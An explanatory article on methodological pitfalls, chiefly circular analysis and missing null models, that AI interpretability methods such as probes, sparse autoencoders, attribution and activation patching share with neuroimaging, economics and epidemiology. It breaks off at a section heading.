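# Known methodological problems that reappeared when AI interpretability borrowed its methods

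## Where interpretability's methods came from and how borrowing can be traced

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the field to the 1980s and early 1990s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that small networks learn interpretable internal features and Jeffrey Elman followed a network's internal states as it processed a sentence word by word.

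Many of the field's current methods closely resemble methods from other fields. More than a decade before probes became popular in language research, neuroscientists were using brain scans to predict what a person was looking at. Economists had a theory for dividing a joint cost among several participants, and epidemiologists had one for dividing a drug's effect among the pathways through which it acts.

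Those older fields had also learned how these methods can lead to wrong conclusions. Seven of their errors recur in interpretability: using the same data to select what to study and to measure it; failing to compare results with a null model; inferring from activity that a particular process is under way; assuming that a system uses the information a decoder can extract from it; inferring a signal's location from a decoder's weights; trusting attribution scores that change with an arbitrary baseline; and overlooking confounders in mediation analysis. The older fields had developed remedies for them, and published texts can partly show whether interpretability researchers borrowed these remedies along with the methods.

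### The basic methods, on one film review

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) built a set of short movie reviews and used it to look for sentiment inside GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and the openly available Pythia models. The reviews were texts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". A language model is a network that assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a competent one rates "great" above "terrible" here. If "horrible" and "hated" replace "incredible" and "enjoyed", the order reverses.

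A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every word as a vector, *a*, a list of numbers in which each number is the activation of one unit. The numbers have no labels such as "sentiment", so researchers have to find out what the vector contains.

A probe is the simplest way to do it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the basic idea: train a classifier to predict some property from the model's internal representations. For sentiment, the researcher collects the vectors at the adjective from many positive and negative reviews and fits a logistic regression,

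p(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*w* · *a*)),

where *w* is a vector of weights. The language model itself stays as it was. If the regression also does well on new reviews, the activations carry information about sentiment, and *w* picks out a direction in the space of activations. Tigges and colleagues looked for such a direction with five methods. The logistic regression and a much cruder method, subtracting the average negative vector from the average positive one, gave almost the same answer, with a cosine similarity of 99.1% (100% means an identical direction). A random direction scored 0.5% against either.

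A researcher using a probe decides in advance what to look for, but one using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't have to. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then inspect the texts on which a dictionary element, or latent, is active, and name it. For example, they might label a latent "positive evaluation" if it is active on words of praise. SAEs are appealing because single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. Early researchers found this when they studied networks one unit at a time, in the spirit of the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

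Neither probes nor sparse autoencoders establish what a model's output depends on. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) class sparse autoencoders as correlational in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, and probes are correlational too. Researchers intervene on the model to identify causes.

To ablate a component, a researcher removes its contribution by replacing its output with zeros, or with its average over some dataset, and then checks how the prediction changes. Researchers can also ablate a single direction in a vector and leave the rest unchanged. When Tigges and colleagues did this to the sentiment direction on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews with human labels, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Nearly half of that loss came from ablating the direction at commas, where the model had accumulated sentiment from the preceding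 words.

Activation patching is more selective. Run the model on "This movie was great" and store the activations. Then run it on "This movie was terrible", but overwrite one component's activation with the stored one. If the prediction moves towards the positive, the output depends on sentiment information in that component. Patching also works along a single direction, and there a good probe can turn out to be a poor lever. In one Pythia model, patching along the logistic-regression direction reversed 16.8% of predictions on the Treebank, while a direction that the researchers had optimised for patching reversed 53.5% and a random one 0.6%. (Each figure is the best across the model's layers.)

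A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. The claimed circuit in GPT-2 for the artificial film reviews has nine attention heads, which move information from one word position to another. Together they pick up sentiment at the adjective and the verb, copy some of it to the last occurrence of "movie", and carry it from all these positions to the end of the text, where the model predicts the next word.

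### Three lines of descent

Probes closely resemble the decoders used earlier in neuroimaging, but two early papers on probes show little sign of borrowing from them. A neuroimaging decoder predicts what a person sees or reads from a recording of brain activity. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, trace probing to this work, citing Cox and Savoy (2003) and Kamitani and Tong (2005), and date its introduction to artificial networks to 2016, when several groups published the idea. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers and drew their motivation from information theory; their reference list contains no brain-imaging study. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, trained classifiers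 to recover a sentence's length, words and word order from a single vector, and their related work section covers only language and embeddings.

So the evidence for calling this line "descent" is weak. Neuroscientists used the same method first, but nothing in either paper suggests that it was borrowed from them. The starting date is also uncertain, since Barez and colleagues include two 2015 papers, by Gupta and by Köhn, among those that made probing popular.

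Sparse autoencoders come from a separate line of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, which goes back to the 1990s, but they are used much like probes. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) treats them as a kind of unsupervised probe, open to many of the same criticisms.

The second line is attribution, and here the debt is explicit. An attribution method divides a prediction among the features of the input, so that each word of a review gets a share of the score for "positive". Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a well-known one, integrated gradients, and stated where the mathematics had come from. Economists had studied how to divide the cost of a project among participants with different demands. Put the network's output in place of the cost and the input features in place of the demands, and the problem is mathematically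 the same. Integrated gradients correspond to a cost-sharing method from Aumann and Shapley's work of 1974. The shares *aᵢ* add up to a fixed total,

Σ *aᵢ* = F(*x*) − F(*x′*),

where F is the network's output, *x* the actual input and *x′* a baseline input that stands for the absence of the features. The theorem about which methods satisfy the desired axioms also came from outside machine learning, from a 2004 paper by Friedman.

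Researchers later used gradient-based attribution to assign credit for a model's output to neurons and attention heads instead of input words. Yet according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from such attribution methods, which had attracted growing scepticism by 2020.

Activation patching belongs to the third line. Epidemiologists and psychologists use mediation analysis to estimate how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. In one of Judea Pearl's examples, a drug has a side effect that patients treat with aspirin, and the aspirin is a mediator because it also affects the disease. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as mediators, and cited Robins and Greenland (1992)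 and Pearl (2001) for the method.

Their case was gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse" the ratio rose to 13.1. To find the indirect effect through one neuron, they left "nurse" in the text, set that neuron to the value it takes with "man", and measured how far the ratio moved. Mueller and colleagues write the indirect effect in a general form:

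IE = m(*x* | z = z₁) − m(*x* | do(z = z₂)).

Here m is a measure of the output on input *x*, z is the component, z₁ is its natural value, and z₂ is the value the researcher sets it to. The procedure is called activation patching if z₂ comes from another input, and ablation if z₂ is zero or an average.

| Source field | What its researchers did | Counterpart in networks | Citation of the source field |
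|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroimaging (Cox and Savoy 2003; Kamitani and Tong 2005) | Predicted what a person sees from brain activity | Probes | None in Alain and Bengio; none in the related-work section of Adi and colleagues |
| Cost-sharing theory in economics (Aumann and Shapley 1974) | Divided a joint cost among participants | Attribution to input features, later to internal components | Explicit in Sundararajan and colleagues |
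| Mediation analysis in epidemiology and psychology (Robins and Greenland 1992; Pearl 2001) | Separated direct from indirect effects | Activation patching and ablation | Explicit in Vig and colleagues |

### What counts as inheriting a remedy

A method and its safeguards can travel separately. Four outcomes are possible:

- An inherited remedy came with the method. The first people to use the borrowed method on networks also applied the source field's safeguard, and their papers show it in the experiments as well as in the references.
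- A later import arrived when the method was already in use, with a citation to the source field. Ivanova and colleagues are a clear instance: five years after the probing papers of 2016, they set out lessons from neuroscience for the design of probes.
- A rediscovery is equivalent to the source field's remedy, but its authors published it without reference to that field.
- The remedy is not yet in common use. The source field has one, and somebody may even have proposed it for networks, but most published work goes without.

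Reference lists and publication dates usually show whether a remedy was borrowed or developed independently. Shared authors can also suggest a route between fields. John Hewitt had already published on probes for language models when he wrote with Ivanova and Zaslavsky, who also co-authored a paper on linear models in cognitive neuroscience, so it is easy to see how the knowledge passed between the two fields. When a paper cites no source for a remedy, the remedy's form offers a hint. A neural network version with its own name and derivation looks independent, whereas one that reproduces incidental details of the original, such as its notation, was probably borrowed.

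All of this evidence is circumstantial. A missing citation does not prove ignorance, because authors leave out what they regard as common knowledge and what they have no room for. Yonatan Belinkov, for example, co-authored both the probing study by Adi and colleagues and the mediation study by Vig and colleagues, which is presented partly as an answer to the weakness of probes. He knew how probes work, whatever the mediation study cites. Two fields can also get the same method from a third. Brain decoders and probes are both ordinary machine-learning classifiers, so a precaution used with both, such as testing on held-out data, may have come from machine learning.

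References alone cannot establish that a paper took a remedy from the work it cites. An author can, for example, cite Pearl for the definition of an indirect effect without addressing the assumptions behind it.

Citation trails can also be wrong. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that Neel Nanda's popular 2022 guide credited activation patching to ROME, a paper from that year on editing language models, although Vig's and Atticus Geiger's groups had both applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. A newcomer who followed the guide could easily have missed the paper that leads back to Pearl and the epidemiologists. In 2023, Nanda and Geiger both co-authored the sentiment study by Tigges and colleagues, which credits the 2020 work.

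### Two communities with different reading lists

The ROME episode fits a larger pattern. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two groups that studied the insides of language models in parallel. The older group grew out of computational linguistics from about 2016 and had its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018. The newer group began in computer vision, with the work on circuits that Olah and others published from 2020, and moved to language models in 2021 without engaging the researchers already studying them. Many of its recruits came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that language models might pose an existential risk. Until mid-2023 the newer group shared most of its results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and popular introductions to the field often started with literature from 2021 or 2022.

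Members of the older group complained publicly that the newcomers did not engage with earlier work. One of them, Jacob Andreas, referred to the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Saphra and Wiegreffe add that the newer group was also repeating the older group's debates, including the one over correlation and causation.

Someone whose reading starts in 2021 will miss much of the criticism of probes that language researchers had published by then, and is even less likely to come across the neuroimaging literature behind it. People writing forum posts also don't have to cite anything, so the textual evidence of where remedies came from is poorest where one would expect rediscoveries.

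The account has weaknesses. Saphra and Wiegreffe published it at BlackboxNLP, the older group's workshop, and they support the charge of reinvention with examples and social-media posts rather than a citation count. They also assign papers to a community by the lead authors' networks and background, so some of the separation follows from the definition. More importantly, the split came too late to explain everything. The probing papers of 2016 showed no trace of brain imaging, and they appeared before the newer group existed.

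The division has also narrowed since. Barez and colleagues, who include Saphra, say the scattered communities are increasingly converging under the name "mechanistic interpretability", and their survey covers the criticism of probing alongside sparse autoencoders and circuits. Separate reading lists could therefore plausibly explain why remedies went missing between about 2020 and 2024, but they are a poor explanation for gaps that opened earlier or persist today.

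## Selecting and testing on the same data (circular analysis)

Circular analysis means using the same data to choose what to study and to measure its effect. In any large set of measurements, some look impressive by luck. If a researcher picks those out and reports how strong they are, the reported strength is partly due to luck. Neuroscientists, who also call the error double dipping, argued publicly about it in 2009, several years before the first papers on probes.

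### Two surveys of brain-imaging papers

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and records a signal from each that depends on the oxygen in the blood. One image has between 40,000 and 500,000 voxels, too many to discuss individually, so researchers select a group of voxels and summarise its activity in a single number. The analysis can become circular when they select the group.

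Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, started from a suspicion that published results were too good. Studies of emotion and personality often reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and a questionnaire score. One had found 0.88 between activity in a frontal brain region and the distress that 13 people reported after a staged social rejection. Noisy measurements shouldn't correlate that strongly, because noise in either one weakens the correlation:

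r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

Reliability is how similar a measurement's results are when it is repeated. It is about 0.8 for personality questionnaires and about 0.7 for voxel measurements, so even a perfect relationship between the two should give an observed correlation just under 0.75.

The method sections were too short to explain the discrepancy, so Vul and colleagues emailed questions about 55 articles and got details on 53. In 28 of those 53 (53%), the researchers had correlated every voxel with the questionnaire score, kept the voxels with high correlations, and used the same scans to calculate the correlation they reported for those voxels. Most of the implausibly high values came from these 28 articles.

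Vul and colleagues showed in a simulation that this procedure can produce high correlations from random noise. They generated 1,000 experiments, each with ten subjects and 10,000 voxels, and kept the voxels whose positive correlation with an equally random "personality score" passed p < 0.01. With ten subjects, a voxel needs a correlation above roughly 0.7 to pass, so the selected voxels were guaranteed to have a high average correlation, and the scatter plots also looked convincing.

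Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, checked every fMRI paper that five leading journals published in 2008. Of these 134 papers, 57 (42%) contained at least one circular analysis, according to the journalist Sharon Begley in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer*. Scientifically Sound's *Double dipping in science* (2019) reports that the analysis was unclear in a further 14%. The 42% isn't directly comparable with Vul's 53%, because Vul and colleagues looked only at articles that correlated brain activity with a personal trait.

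Kriegeskorte's group also ran a simulation in which they selected a brain region because it responded more to condition A than to condition D, then used the same data to compare A with B. The simulated responses to A and B were equal, but the selected region showed a significant difference, according to a page about the paper from MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge. The noise that had made A look larger than D in those voxels also made A look larger than B. When the researchers defined the region on independent data, the false difference disappeared. A later measurement can therefore be biased if it shares noise with the selection, even when it tests a different contrast from the one used to select the region.

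### What the critics disputed

*Perspectives on Psychological Science* printed several replies to Vul and colleagues in the same issue. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) argues that the criticised studies made only one statistical inference, when they tested every voxel to find those with reliable correlations, and that the correlation they plotted afterwards was only descriptive. On this view, Vul's questionnaire asked researchers how they had made their plots, then wrongly treated the answers as evidence of how they had done their statistical tests. The reply also uses the survey's data to estimate that the correlations were inflated by only about 0.12 on average.

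Circularity doesn't by itself make an effect unreal. Vul and colleagues concede that if researchers correctly adjust the threshold for the number of voxels tested, a correlation that passes should be real, though weaker than reported. But readers take a reported correlation of 0.88 as the size of the effect, and it's worthless as an estimate of that size. In their reply to the comments, Vul and colleagues distinguished this common error from a rarer and more damaging one, then known in only two papers, according to Discover's *The Voodoo Strikes Back*.

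The figure of 0.12 is weaker than it looks, because the non-circular correlations used for comparison were inflated too. Vul and colleagues had already warned against using the non-circular correlations in their sample, which clustered around 0.6, as a guide to the true values. With samples this small, correlations much below 0.5 would often have missed significance, and journals mostly print significant results.

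Other critics found nothing new in the charge. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, called the argument overstated and said it came down to two points neuroimagers already knew. *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"* (2009) describes the error as a form of selection bias that is neither new nor unique to fMRI. That description is fair, and it matters for who could have learned the remedy from whom. But it is a poor defence of a field in which around half of the surveyed papers had made the mistake.

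### The best of 32,768 latents

A researcher using a sparse autoencoder is in much the same position as one analysing a brain scan. Suppose the autoencoder has 32,768 latents, none of them related to sentiment, and the researcher has 100 film reviews, half of them positive. The researcher computes the correlation between each latent's activation and the sentiment label, then picks the latent with the highest correlation.

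For a single unrelated latent, the correlation over *n* prompts varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*, which is 0.1 for 100 prompts. If the correlations are roughly normal, a value above 0.4 lies four standard deviations out and has a probability of about 0.000032. That sounds negligible, but there are many latents:

32,768 × 0.000032 ≈ 1.

On average, then, one useless latent gets past 0.4. To find the typical value of the best one, ask which threshold all 32,768 independent latents stay below half of the time:

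(1 − *p*)^32,768 = 1/2, so *p* ≈ 0.000021.

This tail probability corresponds to 4.1 standard deviations, or a correlation of about 0.41. On 100 new reviews, the selected latent's expected correlation is zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation is expected to drop because it came from chance patterns in the reviews used to select the latent.

The number of prompts matters far more than the size of the dictionary. Doubling the dictionary raises the highest chance correlation only from 0.41 to about 0.43, whereas using 1,000 prompts lowers it to 0.13 and using 10,000 to 0.04. Selection can also hide a real finding. If one latent truly correlated with sentiment at 0.3, at least one unrelated latent would usually show a higher correlation by chance on 100 prompts. The researcher would then test the wrong latent on new data, find no correlation, and might conclude that the dictionary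 contained no sentiment latent.

Real latents overlap, so there are effectively fewer than 32,768 independent chances. Most of their activations are zero, so the normal curve is only a rough approximation. Accounting for both would change the figure of 0.4 but would not remove the problem.

### Keeping the selection out of the test

Vul and colleagues recommended two remedies. A researcher can choose the voxels without looking at the questionnaire scores, for example by anatomy or by their response to a different task. Or the researcher can split the scans, using one half to find the voxels and the other half to measure the correlation.

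Cross-validation lets researchers test on held-out data when the dataset is small. The researcher leaves out part of the data, fits a model on the rest, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. This avoids circularity only if the researcher also repeats the selection in every round, using only the data for fitting. If the researcher picks the best features on the full dataset and then cross-validates, the test cases have already influenced the selection.

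That is apparently what happened in a well-known study of suicidal thoughts. In 2017 Just and colleagues reported that a classifier could tell 17 people with suicidal ideation from 17 without it by their brain responses to words such as those about death, with an accuracy of 91%. They had tested each person with a classifier trained on the other 33. But the final model used only 6 of 30 words and 5 of about 25 brain regions. Verstynen and Körding (2021), in *A critical reappraisal of predicting suicidal ideation using fMRI*, concluded that the search for these words and regions must have used all 34 people. They ran the original classifier again with parts of the selection undone:

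| Words | Brain regions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 selected | 5 selected | 91% |
| 6 selected | all | 65% |
| all 30 | 5 selected | 59% |
| all 30 | all | 41% |

With 34 people, an accuracy of 41% is about one standard deviation below the 50% expected from guessing. Verstynen and Körding had to infer part of the procedure because the original team had not shared all of its code, and when they tried to repeat the search, they got different features. The groups may still differ, since using every word and region could hide a weak signal in noise, but these data no longer support the 91% accuracy.

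The study appeared eight years after the surveys of 2009, so a field can evidently know and teach a remedy and still publish results that ignore it. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, a review of one laboratory's work, offers a believable explanation. Over several months, researchers alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests until they no longer know which came first. They can make a selection this way without intending to cheat or even noticing that they have made one.

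Brain researchers were still finding new forms of circular analysis in 2026. In *Bias, Measurement Error, and Double-Dipping*, Castellani, Wheelock and colleagues (2026) studied neural networks that predict a patient's traits from a matrix of correlations between brain regions. These networks usually take both their features and the graph that smooths those features from the same noisy matrix. This adds mathematical terms in which the noise in the features multiplies the noise in the graph, and those terms vanish if the graph comes from a separate recording.

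### The same mistake inside a network

Interpretability researchers can repeat this error in several ways. The clearest is the example with 32,768 latents, in which a researcher ranks the latents on a set of prompts and then reports the top latent's score on those same prompts.

Labels are open to it as well. If somebody tests a latent's label on the texts that suggested it, or on others very like them, any coincidence among those texts counts as confirmation. (Labels that fit only a latent's strongest examples are a separate trouble, which belongs with reverse inference.)

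Circular analysis is harder to notice when researchers look for circuits. A researcher patches each component over a set of prompts, keeps the components with the largest average effect, and then checks how much of the behaviour they reproduce. If the check uses the same prompts, a component that mattered only because of a quirk of their wording gets into the circuit and raises the circuit's score. This is much more likely in a search over the tens of thousands of connections between components than in one over the 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2.

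*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a subtler version of this error in recordings from neurons. An experimenter sees no overall effect of a treatment, splits the neurons by how active they were beforehand, and finds that the quiet ones became more active. Extreme values tend to be less extreme when measured again, so the split creates much of the apparent increase. A researcher who compares a model's latents before and after further training could make the same mistake by grouping them by their earlier activity.

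Researchers studying sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia were already guarding against circular analysis in 2023. They found a sentiment direction using artificial film reviews, then tested it on real ones. They reported each patching result for the best layer, which is a form of selection, but they did the same for the random direction they compared it with.

### How large is the drop on new data?

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) separates selection from testing more carefully than any other recent study. It examines PolarBERT, a network that estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice. The researchers divided a million simulated events into five sets that did not overlap. They trained the sparse autoencoder on one set and checked its reconstructions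 on another. They used the third to search for latents that matched physical concepts, the fourth to confirm the matches, and the fifth for interventions. They also fixed the criteria for each verdict before the corresponding test.

Each latent's score was its AUROC, the probability that it is more active on a randomly chosen positive example than on a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5. A latent for bright, clean events scored 0.913 in the search and 0.911 on new events. Another, for events with much auxiliary activity, which often includes detector noise, rose from 0.832 to 0.840.

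There was almost no drop, and the earlier calculation explains why. The dictionary had 1,024 latents and the search set had 69,632 events. Even if only a tenth of those events entered a comparison, the best of 1,024 unrelated latents would reach a correlation of only about 0.04 by chance. Most of the candidates that failed did so during the search, either because they were weak or because their association shrank once the researchers compared events of similar brightness and pulse count. New data from the same source can't expose the second problem, because the misleading association is present there too.

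Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, measured the bias from a milder selection. They trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, and chose a layer and a number of dimensions for each model. To check whether this choice inflated the scores, they used nested cross-validation, in which an inner loop makes the choice and an outer loop scores it on questions not used in the inner loop. The bias in AUROC was +0.005 for Qwen2-7B and −0.026 for GPT-2-Large, whose score varied by about 0.02 between folds. The bias is again close to zero, because choosing among a few dozen layers, most of them similar to their neighbours, offers far fewer chances of a lucky result than choosing among a dictionary of latents.

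Cho and colleagues then added the learned direction to Qwen2-7B's activations while it answered 617 held-out questions, leaving 200 of the 817 for finding the direction. Pushing towards "incorrect" raised the error rate to 0.61, and pushing towards "correct" lowered it to 0.52. A random direction shifted it by less than a percentage point. However, in their list of limitations, they describe the causal tests as run "on each dataset's training partition", which contradicts the description of the questions as held out. If the tests did use the training partition, the nine-point difference comes from questions that helped to choose the direction, and it needs to be replicated on other questions.

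The measured drops are small, but theory predicts small drops in the settings where they were measured. They are therefore no reason to trust a latent that someone picked from tens of thousands using 100 prompts.

### A study that declared its own circularity

In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) looked for an efficient way to decide which latents of Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure, deserve a closer look. For each of 141 latents, a language model tried to pick the odd one out of five protein fragments, four of which activated the latent. Only 17 latents passed this test. They then asked whether one could have predicted which latents would pass.

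Their original idea was stability, meaning that a similar latent appears when the dictionary is retrained from a different random start. Nine of the 17 most stable latents passed, a rate of 53% against 12% for the whole panel. But a simpler measure, how consistently a latent fires on one particular amino acid, did better. That rule selected 25 latents, including 14 of the 17.

Jedryszek and Crook disclose that both results involve choices based on the same data that support them. They took the 141 latents from a band of low activation frequency after an earlier design had found no effect, and warn that they chose the band "with knowledge of where stability helps". They proposed the amino-acid measure only after seeing that it was associated with the judge's accuracy on the same panel. They call these comparisons exploratory and ask for held-out panels.

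Jedryszek and Crook did separate the data in one place. The language model that wrote the labels had seen database annotations of some proteins, so checking its labels against the same database was partly circular. When Jedryszek and Crook rescored the labels without those proteins, no verdict changed. Stricter exclusions left two latents with too little data to test and pushed another below the threshold.

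Disclosure helps readers discount the numbers, but it doesn't give them unbiased ones. A second panel could have provided those cheaply, since the judge cost $28.76 for the full panel and the dictionary has 2,048 latents to draw from. The amino-acid rule may well survive such a test because the effect is large, but its exact advantage over stability is much less certain because there were only 17 successes.

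### Networks have no scanner noise

One might object that this problem applies to brain scans but not to neural networks. A scanner gives a different reading each time, whereas a network given the same prompt twice produces the same activations, apart from tiny numerical differences. Without measurement noise, there would seem to be no chance results to select.

But the example with 32,768 latents had no measurement noise either. The luck came entirely from which 100 film reviews were in the set, and another 100 would have produced a different winner. The objection works only for a claim about those particular reviews, such as that this latent correlates with sentiment at 0.4 on them. Almost all researchers want to claim more than that. A label such as "positive evaluation", or a circuit for predicting sentiment, is meant to hold for texts that nobody has tried yet.

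Chance affects the dictionary as well as the prompts. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained their dictionary four times from different random starts. The latent for auxiliary activity, which had held up well on new events, passed all its checks only in the study's reference dictionary. Two others had a weaker counterpart that failed some of the checks, and the fourth had no counterpart. The latent for bright, clean events passed in three. Testing a latent on new inputs shows whether its behaviour is an accident of the inputs, but checking whether it is an accident of the dictionary requires training more dictionaries.

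Interpretability has no scanner noise, and independent data is often easier to get. A neuroscientist has to find and scan more patients, because a sample of 34 people may be too small to split, while a researcher studying a language model can often just write or download more prompts.

### Where the held-out tests came from

The three 2026 studies show little sign of drawing on the neuroimaging debate. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues list 37 references and Jedryszek and Crook list 14, none of them a neuroimaging paper. Cho and colleagues introduce nested cross-validation in their main text without citing a source. The three studies use machine-learning terms such as "splits", "folds" and "validation sets", and none uses the terms "double dipping" or "circular analysis".

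Machine learning used held-out data long before 2009, and the neuroscientists knew it, so this was not a rediscovery. Vul and colleagues described their split-half remedy as a form of hold-out validation, which they said many fields used, and cited a work from 1993. Verstynen and Körding cite Kriegeskorte's paper for the circularity in the suicide study, alongside a 2010 machine-learning paper about the bias that comes from selecting models. Both fields took the remedy from shared statistical methods, so interpretability researchers have no excuse for lacking a test set, even if they have never read any neuroscience.

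Interpretability researchers could have learned from the brain-imaging literature that people often forget to hold out data when they are selecting what to analyze. People trained in machine learning hold out data when they fit a model. But choosing from a ranked list of latents, or settling on a frequency band after a disappointing first attempt, doesn't feel like fitting, just as choosing voxels didn't. Data used to make these choices still can't provide an independent test of the result. Interpretability inherited held-out testing from machine learning, but whether selection is treated as part of training still depends on the care of each research team.

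## Missing null models, from the dead salmon to the random network

A result that recurs on held-out data may still have nothing to do with what a network learned, because an untrained network might give the same result on the same inputs. To rule this out, a researcher needs a null model, a system that is known to lack the claimed structure and is analysed in the same way. A dead salmon is the best-known example in neuroscience.

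### Sixteen active voxels

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. Ten seconds of photos alternated with twelve seconds of rest. The researchers then ran an ordinary analysis, testing whether the signal in each of 8,064 voxels was stronger during the photos than during rest, with a threshold of p < 0.001 and ignoring clusters of fewer than three voxels. Sixteen voxels came out as active, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity.

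Even at a threshold of 0.001, if no voxel responds to the photos, 8,064 tests produce about eight false positives on average. If the voxels were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.999^8,064, or 99.97%.

Statisticians have two standard ways to limit such errors. The first is to control the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of getting at least one false positive in the whole set of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, holds this rate at 0.05 by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, so each salmon voxel would need a p-value below about 0.000006. The second way is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. This allows a small share of errors, so researchers miss fewer real effects.

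The salmon had no active voxels under either kind of control, even when the researchers relaxed the permitted rate to 0.25. This is unsurprising. Without these controls, the scan showed 16 active voxels, but chance alone would produce about eight, so roughly half could be expected to be false.

The corrections were not new, and every major fMRI package included them. In the full 2010 paper of the same name, Bennett, Baird and colleagues reported that 347 of 490 fMRI studies (71%) in five journals in 2008 used a correction. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 did. Bennett told Live Science, in *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, that he wanted to encourage the minority who still reported uncorrected statistics. The salmon later won an Ig Nobel Prize, and a blogger in Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credited it with changing how researchers think about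 correction, but gave no figures.

The full paper also separates this error from circular analysis, which correction for multiple comparisons doesn't address.

### When no correction helps

Correcting for multiple comparisons worked on the salmon because the main problem was the number of tests. A dead fish's brain doesn't respond to photos, so any voxel whose signal matched their timing did so by chance. In an untrained neural network, the activations often do follow the property that a researcher is looking for, so the same correction is not enough.

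A language model with random weights represents each word by a vector of meaningless numbers, but it always starts from the same vector for the same word. Reviews that contain "awful" therefore produce slightly different average activations from reviews that don't, and a probe can learn the difference. If the probe classifies 65% of 1,000 new reviews correctly, where guessing would give 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, it is 9.5 standard deviations above chance, with a p-value of about 10⁻²¹. Even if the researcher had run 32,768 such tests, a Bonferroni correction would only raise the p-value to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. Adding more reviews would make the p-value even smaller.

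The 65% is not a false positive, because the words carry information about sentiment and so the activations do too. The mistake is to conclude that the model has *learned* something about sentiment. The null model for that claim is the untrained network, so the score to beat is 65%. Correcting for multiple comparisons, even perfectly, does not fix a comparison with the wrong null.

### Saliency maps without a trained model

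Interpretability researchers encountered this second fault in image classification. A saliency map is an image in which an attribution method marks the pixels that supposedly mattered for a prediction. In 2018 researchers judged these maps largely by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed comparing them with maps from networks whose learned weights had been randomized.

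The main test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output end down to the input, and recomputed the saliency map after each step. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change a great deal along the way.

The maps from guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM stayed almost the same even when no learned weights were left, while those from plain gradients and GradCAM changed. Integrated gradients gave mixed results. For one photograph of a junco, the bird's outline remained visible after several steps, although the signs of the scores became random almost at once. The method multiplies a gradient by the input image, so the image shows through even when the gradient is noise.

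In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, which a viewer could easily take for a reasonable explanation.

The maps that failed looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter with no trained model. People see the outline of a bird in the map and assume that the network used it. This mistake involved no significance test, so correcting for multiple comparisons would not have prevented it.

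Whether a method passed turned out to depend on the details of the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome varies with the data. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the outcome also depends on how the weights are randomised. The test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to the maps from its own new model.

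### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

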